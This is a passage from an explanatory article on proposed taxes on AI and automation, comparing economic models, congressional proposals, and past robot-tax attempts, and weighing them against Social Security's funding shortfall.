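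If Congress can't change the other taxes, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an automation tax of about 10 percent, which would raise employment by 1.1 percent, or about 1.8 million jobs in a workforce of roughly 160 million employed people. The tax would apply only where machines barely outperform people, because automating those tasks eliminates jobs and saves firms very little. Gates's worker on $20 an hour costs an employer $21.53. A firm facing the 10 percent tax would replace that worker only if the machine cost less than about $19.35 an hour. A robot costing $10 an hour would not be taxed, and Acemoglu and colleagues would often subsidize machines with such a large advantage.

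Their tax is therefore nearly the opposite of Gates's levy, which would raise most of its money from machines that are far cheaper than people. A tax that works by stopping firms from automating raises little money, because it leaves little automation to tax. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) shows the extreme case, a tax that deters all automation and raises no money.

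Two economists published critical comments alongside Acemoglu and colleagues' paper. One of them, Lawrence Katz, doubted that a tax authority could tell which tasks a piece of software affects. His example was self-driving trucks, which might at first replace drivers for a small saving but later make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets and jobs appear. He also cited French research in which automation increased employment in industries that compete internationally.

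Eric Zwick questioned the model's assumption that the supply of capital responds to tax about as much as the supply of labor does. The model sets the response of capital at 0.65, meaning that a 1 percent rise in what investors keep after tax increases the supply by 0.65 percent. An earlier study that Zwick cited put it between 6 and 14. If investors respond that strongly, the best tax on capital is much lower and the tax code may not favor machines too much. Zwick also thought the estimates exaggerated the effect of fast write-offs, which only postpone tax. He was confident that an automation tax would at least create work for accountants.

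### When firms ignore the cost of layoffs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) supports a much larger tax. It argues that firms automate too much because most of the sales lost when laid-off workers stop buying things would have gone to other firms.

Suppose ten firms in an industry each employ people at $50,000 a year, and AI can do the same job for $15,000. A firm that replaces one worker saves $35,000 a year. In the paper's example, laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore costs the ten firms a total of $17,500 in annual sales, but the firm that laid off the worker loses only a tenth of that, or $1,750.

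| | One firm's view | All ten firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved, minus the cost of AI | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Lost sales | $1,750 | $17,500 |
| Gain before the cost of adapting the job | $33,250 | $17,500 |

Each additional job costs more to adapt to AI than the last. A single firm will keep automating until that cost reaches $33,250, but the ten firms together would earn the most by stopping at $17,500. Each firm would therefore automate nearly twice as many jobs as would maximize the industry's profits, even if its managers understood what was happening. An agreement to stop would fail because every firm would gain by breaking it.

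A tax of $15,750 a year on each automated job would correct this. That amount equals the sales that the other nine firms lose, and is about twice the payroll tax on a $50,000 salary. A tax on profits would not help, because it would reduce the firm's savings and costs by the same share. A universal basic income would support people who lost their jobs, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that it would not change the incentive to automate.

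These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of what is happening. In the basic version of the model, business owners spend none of their gains on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let some of that money return to the industry, the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear. A central bank could also replace some of the lost spending by cutting interest rates, as it would in an ordinary recession. The case for this tax is therefore strongest if layoffs come faster than the rest of the economy can adjust.

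Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also discuss research by Beraja and Zorzi, who find that firms automate too much, but for a different reason. People who lose their jobs often can't borrow enough to live on while they look for new ones, and firms don't take that hardship into account. Firms would automate too much for this reason even if each industry had only one firm.

### Taxing consumption, profits or AI

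In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask what governments should tax if AI eventually does nearly all the work. They calculate that a tax on labor can raise at most *s* ÷ (1 + *es*) of output, where *s* is labor's share of national income and *e* is how strongly people's work responds to tax. The next table uses an *e* of 0.5.

| Labor's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
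|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American taxes equal about a quarter of GDP. If labor's share fell to 30 percent, even an 87 percent tax on labor could barely raise that much.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming. For someone who lives on wages, a 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on pay, since $100 of pay buys $80 worth of goods either way. But the tax on purchases also reaches people who live on existing wealth, and it doesn't discourage saving. A rate of about 37.5 percent would replace all American taxes. Retirees would pay the tax when they spent their savings, though the model returns the revenue to everyone in equal payments, so people who spend little would gain overall.

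Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax only on AI that consumers buy. An insurer would pay no token tax on the AI that handles its claims, because the consumption tax would apply to the insurance policies it sells. Irwin and colleagues are less worried about taxing business use. They compare several kinds of robot tax and conclude that a token tax is the only one that measures AI use, is easy to audit and poses little risk to innovation. They rate a levy triggered by layoffs as hard to audit, and a tax on computation as a high risk to innovation.

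Korinek and Lockwood also favor taxing profits above the return that investors need, because companies would still make the investments that produce those profits. Kelly's excess-profits tax has the same aim. But a high profit may be a reward for taking a risk that usually fails, as in the earlier example of ten startups. Korinek and Lockwood would tax ordinary returns on capital only if inequality was high and consumption taxes couldn't go any higher, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues would raise the tax on capital now.

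*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) also recommends higher consumption taxes if machines can easily replace unskilled workers, with the extra money going to those who lose their jobs. Staff at the International Monetary Fund advised governments in 2024 against a special tax on AI and suggested improving taxes on capital income instead.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems come to own most capital and use much of the economy's output for their own purposes. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then miss most of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly, which could include taxes on robots and computing hardware. In the simplest version of their model, the best rate depends on how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and is about 4 percent of the capital a year. With other plausible assumptions it is 11 percent.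 Nobody knows whether such an economy will ever exist, so this is weak support for taxing robots in 2026. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the paper.

### Does automation reduce tax revenue?

Gates wants his levy to replace the taxes that workers would have paid. Guerreiro and colleagues reject that reason for taxing robots because in their model automation makes the economy larger and increases total tax revenue.

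Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) find in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* that automation can raise tax revenue and still increase the deficit. They model the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax labor more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12 percent larger, but tax revenue grows by a smaller percentage because a larger share of income goes to capital. If governments meet people's demand for better health care and education as they grow richer, the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of the economy's output. If governments keep those services as they are, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of output.

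Pensions differ from hospitals and schools in this respect. Bastani and colleagues find that if cash benefits rise only with prices or wages, they shrink relative to the economy by enough to offset the larger deficit. New Social Security pensions rise with average wages, and those already being paid rise with prices. But the finding applies to government budgets as a whole, and Social Security depends almost entirely on a tax on wages.

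### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Andrew Lautz, who was director of tax policy at the Bipartisan Policy Center in June, told Roll Call that the proposals make sense if AI is the broadest technological disruption since the World Wide Web. He said "we don't know" whether it will be, but thought it had the potential. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation would stick to reforms that are useful whether or not AI proves that disruptive. One such reform would be to make taxes on labor and capital more equal, which Acemoglu and colleagues recommended before ChatGPT existed. The Tax Foundation would want to do that without raising the tax on investment.

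*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) is more favorable to early action. It argues that governments can introduce a tax faster than most AI regulation, because companies already file returns and officials already audit them. It also favors spending some of the revenue on government oversight of AI. But it says each tax should match a specific harm, and it accepts that "AI-ness" is hard to define.

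The economic models give another reason not to wait too long. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a robot tax does the most good in the first decade, while many workers are still in occupations they chose before the machines arrived. If Congress waited ten years for clear evidence, the best rate in the model would have fallen from 7 to 3 percent. But if AI creates as many good jobs as it eliminates, even a small early tax would do more harm than good. Lautz's uncertainty therefore supports a low rate more than a high one, but it doesn't rule out a tax.

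### What governments have tried

The European Parliament considered a robot tax in February 2017, the month Gates first proposed one. Members removed the idea from a resolution on robotics and then passed the rest by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to TNW's *How Bill Gates uses AI, and why he thinks nobody is preparing*. The robotics industry welcomed the result. Mady Delvaux, who led the work on the resolution, complained that some of her colleagues had refused to have a forward-looking debate about workers.

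The resolution still asked the European Commission to examine whether social security systems would remain viable as robots spread. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, so even a vote for the tax would have been only a request. In June 2017 Andrus Ansip, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, answered "No way" when asked if he would support a robot tax, as Samuelson (2017) reports in *EU Commissioner Says No to Bill Gates' Robot Tax Idea*. According to TNW, no member state has proposed a tax on AI models since. Because no such tax is in force, researchers have not been able to measure the effects of one.

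The San Francisco campaign didn't produce a tax either. Jane Kim, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, took the idea from Gates's 2017 interview and discussed it with technology leaders, policymakers and unions. In *Bill Gates' Plan to Tax Robots Could Become a Reality*, Price (2017) reports that businesses would have paid when a robot took over a person's job, and that the money would have gone to displaced workers or some form of basic income. The tax would have been especially difficult for a city, because a company could avoid it by automating an office across the bay in Oakland.

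South Korea went further, and many reports called its policy the world's first robot tax. Companies there had been able to subtract between 3 and 7 percent of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bills. In 2017 the government decided to reduce this credit by up to 2 percentage points, or up to $20,000 on a $1 million robot. For the buyer, a 2-point cut is much like a 2 percent tax on the robot, which is within the range that Dizikes reports for Costinot and Werning's study. But companies still got a subsidy if any of the credit remained.

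Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that the Korean policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. But the change was so small that its effect would be hard to separate from everything else that happened at the time. For example, South Korea raised its minimum wage by 16 percent in 2018, which gave employers a much stronger reason to automate.

The United States has tried the opposite policy, larger tax breaks for equipment, and researchers have measured its effects more thoroughly. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found employment grew by 2 percent more in counties whose industries gained more from faster write-offs, while wages didn't change. Some of those jobs may have come from firms that make or install the equipment. In his comment on the paper, Zwick cites another study that found companies that bought more equipment because of the tax breaks employed more skilled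 workers and fewer unskilled ones. Total employment can therefore rise even as the workers whom Guerreiro and colleagues want to protect lose their jobs.

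## Would any of these taxes pay for pensions?

Casar, Kelly, Sanders, Warren and Wyden would spend the money from their AI taxes on something other than Social Security. Gates modeled his levy on the payroll tax that finances pensions, but Congress would have to pass a law assigning its revenue to the trust funds.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Who pays | What triggers it | Revenue | Where the money would go | Any for Social Security? |
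|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Automated work | Companies that use machines or AI | A machine does work a person could do | $7,650 a year for each $50,000 job | Not settled; he mentions retraining and the safety net | Only if Congress assigns it |
| Casar | AI sales or tokens | AI companies | AI sales or use; rates rise when U-4 unemployment passes 5% | $3 billion for each $100 billion of sales | Trust fund for a jobs program | No |
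| Kelly | Online ads, AI use, excess profits | Largest technology companies | Ad sales, AI output, profit above normal | No official figure; up to $5 billion per point of ad tax | AI Horizon Fund | No |
| Sanders | Half of each company's stock | Large AI companies | AI receipts above $200 million a year | About $7 trillion in shares, once | Payments to residents, public services | No |
| Warren | Data center electricity, wealth, large corporate profits | Data center operators, the very rich, big corporations | Power use, net worth, reported profit | No rates; $1.8 billion from electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Health care, education, jobs, unemployment insurance | No |
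| Wyden | Data center receipts | Data center operators | Selling or using data center services | No rate; about $7 billion at 3% | Help for displaced workers | No |

The figure for Wyden's tax assumes that every data center earns as much per megawatt as the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example. American data centers used as much power in 2023 as 200 such sites, and each site would owe $36 million at 3 percent. Wyden's exemptions would lower the total, and the data centers built since 2023 would raise it.

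The proposals differ most in what would happen to their revenue if jobs disappeared. Gates's levy would bring in more money with every job a machine took over, and Casar's rates would rise with unemployment. Revenue from the other four plans depends on profits, share prices, advertising or the number of data centers, all of which could fall in a year when many people lost their jobs.

Only Sanders's plan is clearly on the same scale as the pension shortfall. Its 5 percent payout would be $350 billion a year on paper, more than the gap between Social Security's spending and its tax income this year. But at the dividend rate in the earlier example, the fund would receive only $35 billion a year in cash. Sanders has also promised the money to everyone, not just retirees.

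OpenAI makes a more direct argument about pensions than any of the five members of Congress. In its April policy paper, the company warned that payroll tax revenue will fall as AI replaces workers, putting Social Security at risk, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. It said taxes on automation could help close the gap without slowing AI adoption.

### How much taxed pay has AI displaced?

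AI reduces Social Security's income only if it reduces earnings below the ceiling. Those earnings began shrinking relative to the economy long before chatbots existed. Taxable payroll fell from about 41 percent of GDP in 1983 to 34 percent in 2025, according to research from AARP, a membership organization for older Americans, cited in *Higher payroll taxes could keep Social Security safe until 2059* (Blake, 2026).

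Rising inequality in pay explains about half of that fall. Pay below the ceiling on taxable earnings made up 90 percent of all wages in 1983 and makes up 82.5 percent now, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *1983 v. 2032*, because pay above the ceiling has grown much faster. That alone would have reduced taxable payroll from 41 to 37.6 percent of GDP. Most of the rest comes from workers receiving a smaller share of income, and from employers providing more of workers' compensation as health insurance and other untaxed benefits.

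AI can't have caused much of this. The share of earnings the ceiling covers had already fallen to about 83 percent by 2020, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*. Employees' compensation also began falling as a share of national income decades ago, from the mid-to-high 50s in the postwar decades to 51.9 percent in 2024.

AARP calculates that if taxable payroll had stayed at 41 percent of GDP, Social Security would have collected an extra $10.8 trillion in taxes and interest between 1984 and 2034. With that money, its two trust funds together could have paid full benefits until 2059.

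This weakens one argument for ignoring AI's effect on the tax base. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from a Washington think tank that generally favors new technology, says the base would erode only if labor's share fell "dramatically and persistently." It considers that very unlikely because displaced workers find other jobs. It may well be right about the jobs, but the fall since 1983 averaged only about a sixth of a percentage point of GDP a year and still brought the funds' exhaustion forward by 25 years.

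Employers' announcements are the most quoted evidence of jobs lost to AI. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 job cuts announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Taxable earnings average roughly $59,000 per worker, so if all the workers affected had stayed out of work for a year, Social Security would have lost about $400 million. Even ten times as many cuts would affect only 0.3 percent of taxable payroll.

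Employers' explanations for layoffs are weak evidence of whether AI replaced workers. A company that hired too many people or lost customers looks better to investors if it says AI is making it more efficient. Many people will believe it, since 27 percent of respondents in an August Gallup survey worried that technology could soon make their jobs obsolete, Roll Call reports. Another company might lay off staff to pay for new data centers, so AI would be the reason for the layoffs even though it hadn't taken over the workers' tasks. Employers can also understate AI's role to avoid bad publicity, and they would have more reason to do so if Congress taxed them for replacing workers.

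Announcements also leave out people whom companies never hired. Payroll records are better evidence because researchers can use them to compare exposed occupations with others, regardless of what employers say. The Stanford study of young workers made this comparison and found a 19 percent gap in employment, the clearest sign so far that AI is affecting jobs. The loss to Social Security would still be small. If AI kept a million more young people out of jobs paying $40,000 a year, the program would lose $5 billion a year in contributions, and the lost wages would be less than 0.4 percent of taxable payroll. The loss would grow if those people never reached the better-paid jobs that usually follow.

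### What displaced wages would cost

Social Security will spend $1,696.8 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), and the Trustees put this at 15.37 percent of taxable payroll. Dividing one by the other gives a taxable payroll of about $11.0 trillion. The revenue lost to automation is then:

*12.4% × share of taxable payroll displaced × $11.0 trillion*

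If AI displaced 1 percent of taxable payroll, Social Security would lose $13.6 billion a year in payroll taxes. A 3 percent levy on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion. That equals the contributions of about 400,000 average workers, or less than 16 hours of Social Security's spending.

The next table gives the tax rate on AI sales needed to cover each loss, assuming the tax doesn't reduce sales. The last two rows show the shortfall that exists without AI.

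| | Amount per year | Rate needed on $100 billion of AI sales | Rate needed on $1 trillion of AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces 1% of taxable payroll | $13.6 billion | 13.6% | 1.4% |
| AI displaces 5% | $68.2 billion | 68.2% | 6.8% |
| AI displaces 10% | $136.4 billion | 136.4% | 13.6% |
| Spending minus tax income in 2026 | $270 billion | 270% | 27% |
| 75-year gap, at 2026 payroll | $486 billion | 486% | 49% |

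If AI took over a tenth of all taxed work, AI sales would rise too, but probably not by enough. Suppose an AI service costs a tenth of the wage it replaces, as in the earlier example of the $5,000 service and the $50,000 worker. Replacing $1.1 trillion in wages would add $110 billion to AI sales, and a tax on those sales would need a rate of 124 percent to recover the lost contributions. The rate would be the same if AI displaced only 1 percent of payroll, because the sales and the lost contributions would shrink in proportion. If AI cost half as much as the worker, the rate would be about 25 percent. Sales to customers who use AI without replacing anyone would lower it further.

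These loss estimates apply only if displaced workers never earn taxable wages again. If AI displaced workers who earn 10 percent of taxable payroll, but 70 percent of them found jobs at 80 percent of their old pay, taxable payroll would fall by 4.4 percent and Social Security would lose about $60 billion.

The loss also depends on which jobs disappear. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organization RAND, warn that losing highly paid office jobs would reduce federal revenue disproportionately. Social Security would be partly protected because it collects nothing on pay above the ceiling on taxable wages. Most of the lost revenue would be income tax, which goes to the Treasury.

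Smaller pensions would offset some of the lost revenue, but only decades later. A pension depends on a worker's 35 highest-earning years. Someone who earned $50,000 a year but lost the last ten of those years to automation would pay in $62,000 less, including the employer's half. Each dollar of average monthly earnings in this range adds 32 cents to the monthly pension, so the worker would receive about $380 less a month, or $82,000 less over 18 years of retirement.

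Gates's levy would replace the contributions lost when a worker is displaced, but it wouldn't restore the pension benefits that worker loses. The trust fund could gain in the long run, because it would receive the levy and owe the worker less. The worker would be poorer in retirement unless Congress also credited displaced people with earnings, as if they had kept their jobs.

### The shortfall without AI

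Social Security will spend about $270 billion more this year than it collects in taxes. That is twice what it would lose if AI displaced a tenth of taxable payroll. CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) puts the total deficit over the next ten years at $3.8 trillion. AI sales would have to reach $9 trillion, more than a quarter of the American economy, for Casar's 3 percent tax to cover this year's deficit alone.

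Even a perfect version of Gates's levy would barely reduce this shortfall. If it raised exactly what the replaced workers used to pay, Social Security's income would be the same as it would have been without AI, and the retirement fund would still run out in 2032. The levy would reduce the shortfall only if it also taxed work that no one would have been paid to do, such as reading the old medical records in the earlier example.

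Aging affects Social Security more than any job losses from AI have so far. The program had 38 beneficiaries for every 100 workers paying in during 2025, and SSA expects 54 by 2085. If a tenth of today's workers stopped contributing, the number would rise by about 4, to 42, which is about a quarter of the increase SSA already expects.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects a gap of similar size by simulating individual workers and families. Shin (2026), in *Social Security Outlook, June 2026*, puts it at 4.65 percent of taxable payroll. Closing it would take a payroll tax of 17.1 percent instead of 12.4. In this projection the retirement fund lasts until February 2033, a few months longer than the Trustees expect. Shin assumes fewer births than the Trustees do but also much smaller gains in life expectancy, and these differences largely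 cancel out.

### Could AI improve Social Security's finances?

Higher wages from AI would raise payroll tax revenue at first but also pensions later, so estimates of the lasting benefit to Social Security tend to be small. The Penn Wharton Budget Model found that the higher wages would close only 4 percent of the program's deficit, according to Barron's *How AI Could Cause Social Security to Run Out of Money Sooner*. Social Security's trustees make no explicit assumption about AI, a spokesperson told Barron's, but their productivity forecast implicitly includes new technology.

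SSA reports that the Trustees' brighter economic outlook includes an extra 0.28 percentage points of real earnings growth a year until 2035, but narrowed Social Security's funding gap by only 0.10 percentage points of payroll. If an AI boom narrowed the gap by ten times as much, it would still close less than a quarter of it.

The Trustees also publish an optimistic scenario, in which births, immigration and the economy all turn out well. From 2035, average wages grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster than prices, compared with 1.2 in their main projection. The two trust funds together last until 2048 instead of 2034, but the retirement fund alone still runs out in 2035 and can then pay 89 percent of benefits. AI could raise wages faster than this scenario assumes, but it would have to do so within a few years to affect the first benefit cut.

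The Treasury could gain much more than Social Security. Economists at Yale modeled rapid growth from AI combined with a falling share of income for workers, and found that federal revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). With slow growth from AI, revenue would hardly change. In the rapid scenario, Congress could use the extra money to cover most of Social Security's current cash deficit without a new tax on AI, but it would have to change the law, and the rest of the government would want the money too. An extra percentage point of productivity growth each year would raise annual revenue by $834 billion by 2036, according to Reason (2026), but the federal deficit that year would be $4.4 trillion under current policies.

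Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, are more optimistic about growth. They find that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the annual federal deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP. But they estimate that effects specific to AI could cancel more than half of that improvement. Income could shift from wages to more lightly taxed profits, displaced workers could need support, and medical advances from AI could help people live longer.

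Longer lives could cost Social Security more than substantial job losses would. If people draw their pensions for about 20 years, one more year adds about 5 percent to the cost, or roughly $75 billion a year at today's spending. That is more than Social Security would lose if AI displaced 5 percent of taxable payroll. The Trustees already allow for some of this, since they expect men's life expectancy at 65 to rise by 4.4 years by 2100. Shin expects a rise of only 1.6 years, so the same medical advances would worsen the Penn Wharton projection more than the Trustees'.

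Other researchers expect AI to reduce tax revenue. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulates an average rich country under six scenarios. Tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the best scenario and 15 percent lower in the worst. Once the cost of supporting displaced workers is subtracted, the worst result is a 28 percent decline. The United States taxes differently from an average rich country, so these percentages don't apply to it directly, but Social Security depends more on wages than most government budgets do.

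Price and Suresh reach a similar conclusion for the United States. They find that the effect on federal revenue would be like that of a recession even if displaced workers got new jobs with similar pay. If a few companies controlled AI and kept the savings as profit, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the taxes on labor.

Their other scenario is worse for the 2026 proposals. If many companies sold capable AI at close to its running cost, competition would push down prices and profits across the economy. Casar's tax on sales would bring in less, Kelly's tax on excess profits might bring in nothing from AI, and Sanders's shares would lose much of their value. Workers could lose as many jobs, or more, because AI would be cheaper. Gates's levy would lose less revenue if Congress based it on the human wage, but the tax would then be many times the price of the AI.

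### Raising the ceiling, the rate or other taxes

Congress could close the pension gap without taxing AI. Social Security's actuaries have estimated the effect of dozens of other changes, and the next table compares several of them with Casar's tax. Most of the figures for benefit cuts come from the Social Security Administration's *Summary of Provisions that Would Change the Social Security Program* (2025).

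| Change | Share of the 75-year gap closed |
|---|---|
| Raise the payroll tax rate from 12.4% to 16.65% | 100% |
| Let starting pensions rise only with prices, from 2032 | 74% |
| Reduce the annual cost-of-living increase by 1 point | 51% |
| Tax high earners' investment income at 12.4% | 35% |
| Raise the ceiling to cover 90% of earnings, with no extra pension | 28% |
| The same, with extra pension for those who pay more | 22% |
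| Give Social Security a 3% tax on $100 billion of AI sales | 0.6% |

The actuaries measured the benefit cuts and the investment tax against the 2025 gap of 3.82 percent of payroll. The 2026 gap is larger, so the share of it that each change would close is about a seventh smaller. The percentages also can't simply be added together if Congress combines several changes. For example, a smaller cost-of-living increase saves less if starting pensions are already lower.

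Raising the ceiling would reverse one cause of the shortfall. The Roosevelt Institute calculates that Social Security would have collected $112 billion more in 2025 if the ceiling had still covered 90 percent of wages. A 3 percent tax on AI sales would raise as much only if those sales reached $3.7 trillion. The Institute for New Economic Thinking points out that well-paid professionals, such as doctors and engineers, would pay most of the cost of raising the ceiling, while people who live on investments would pay nothing more.

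Raising the tax rate would close the whole gap, but everyone who works would pay. It could also strengthen the incentive to automate that Gates wants to remove. The payroll tax on a $50,000 salary, including Medicare's part, would rise from $7,650 to $9,775, while employers would still owe no payroll tax on a machine. According to the Social Security Administration's *Methodology for Estimates of Provisions that Affect Social Security*, the actuaries assume that employers would cut pay to offset their half of the increase. The salary would then fall by about $970, and the worker would cost the employer no more than before. If employers couldn't cut pay, because of the minimum wage or a union contract, they would have another reason to automate.

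A tax on investment income would do more to balance the treatment of workers and machines. The Social Security Administration (2026) estimated that a 12.4 percent tax starting at $200,000 for single people would raise 1.34 percent of payroll, or nearly $150 billion a year at today's level. The Social Security Administration (2025) found that a variant would close 32 percent of the gap, compared with 35 percent for this version. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders, receipts from this tax would rise as payroll tax receipts fell, and the government would not have to define a robot or count tokens to collect it.

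A tax on investment income would miss much of the gain from AI, including increases in the value of founders' unsold shares and of shares held in retirement accounts. Investment income also varies more than wages from year to year, so Social Security would need larger reserves to get through a market downturn.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking notes that Sanders and Warren's Social Security Expansion Act would tax investment income to help pay for pensions. That proposal is separate from their plans to tax AI.

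Linking starting pensions to prices instead of wages would save more if AI raised wages. Today, a worker who retires after a long boom gets a pension that reflects the higher wages. Under this change, the pension would keep up only with prices, so retirees would not share in the wage growth and the trust fund would keep most of the extra revenue. If real wages grew by 2 percent a year for 30 years, starting pensions would be about 45 percent lower than under the current formula.

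Paying for pensions with a tax on machines would also change the basis of people's right to a pension. When an adviser told President Franklin Roosevelt in 1941 that the payroll tax had been a mistake, he answered that workers' contributions gave them a right to their pensions, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." A tax on machines would give no particular worker that right. Congress would have to decide who should receive the pensions, and a later Congress could more easily reverse that decision.
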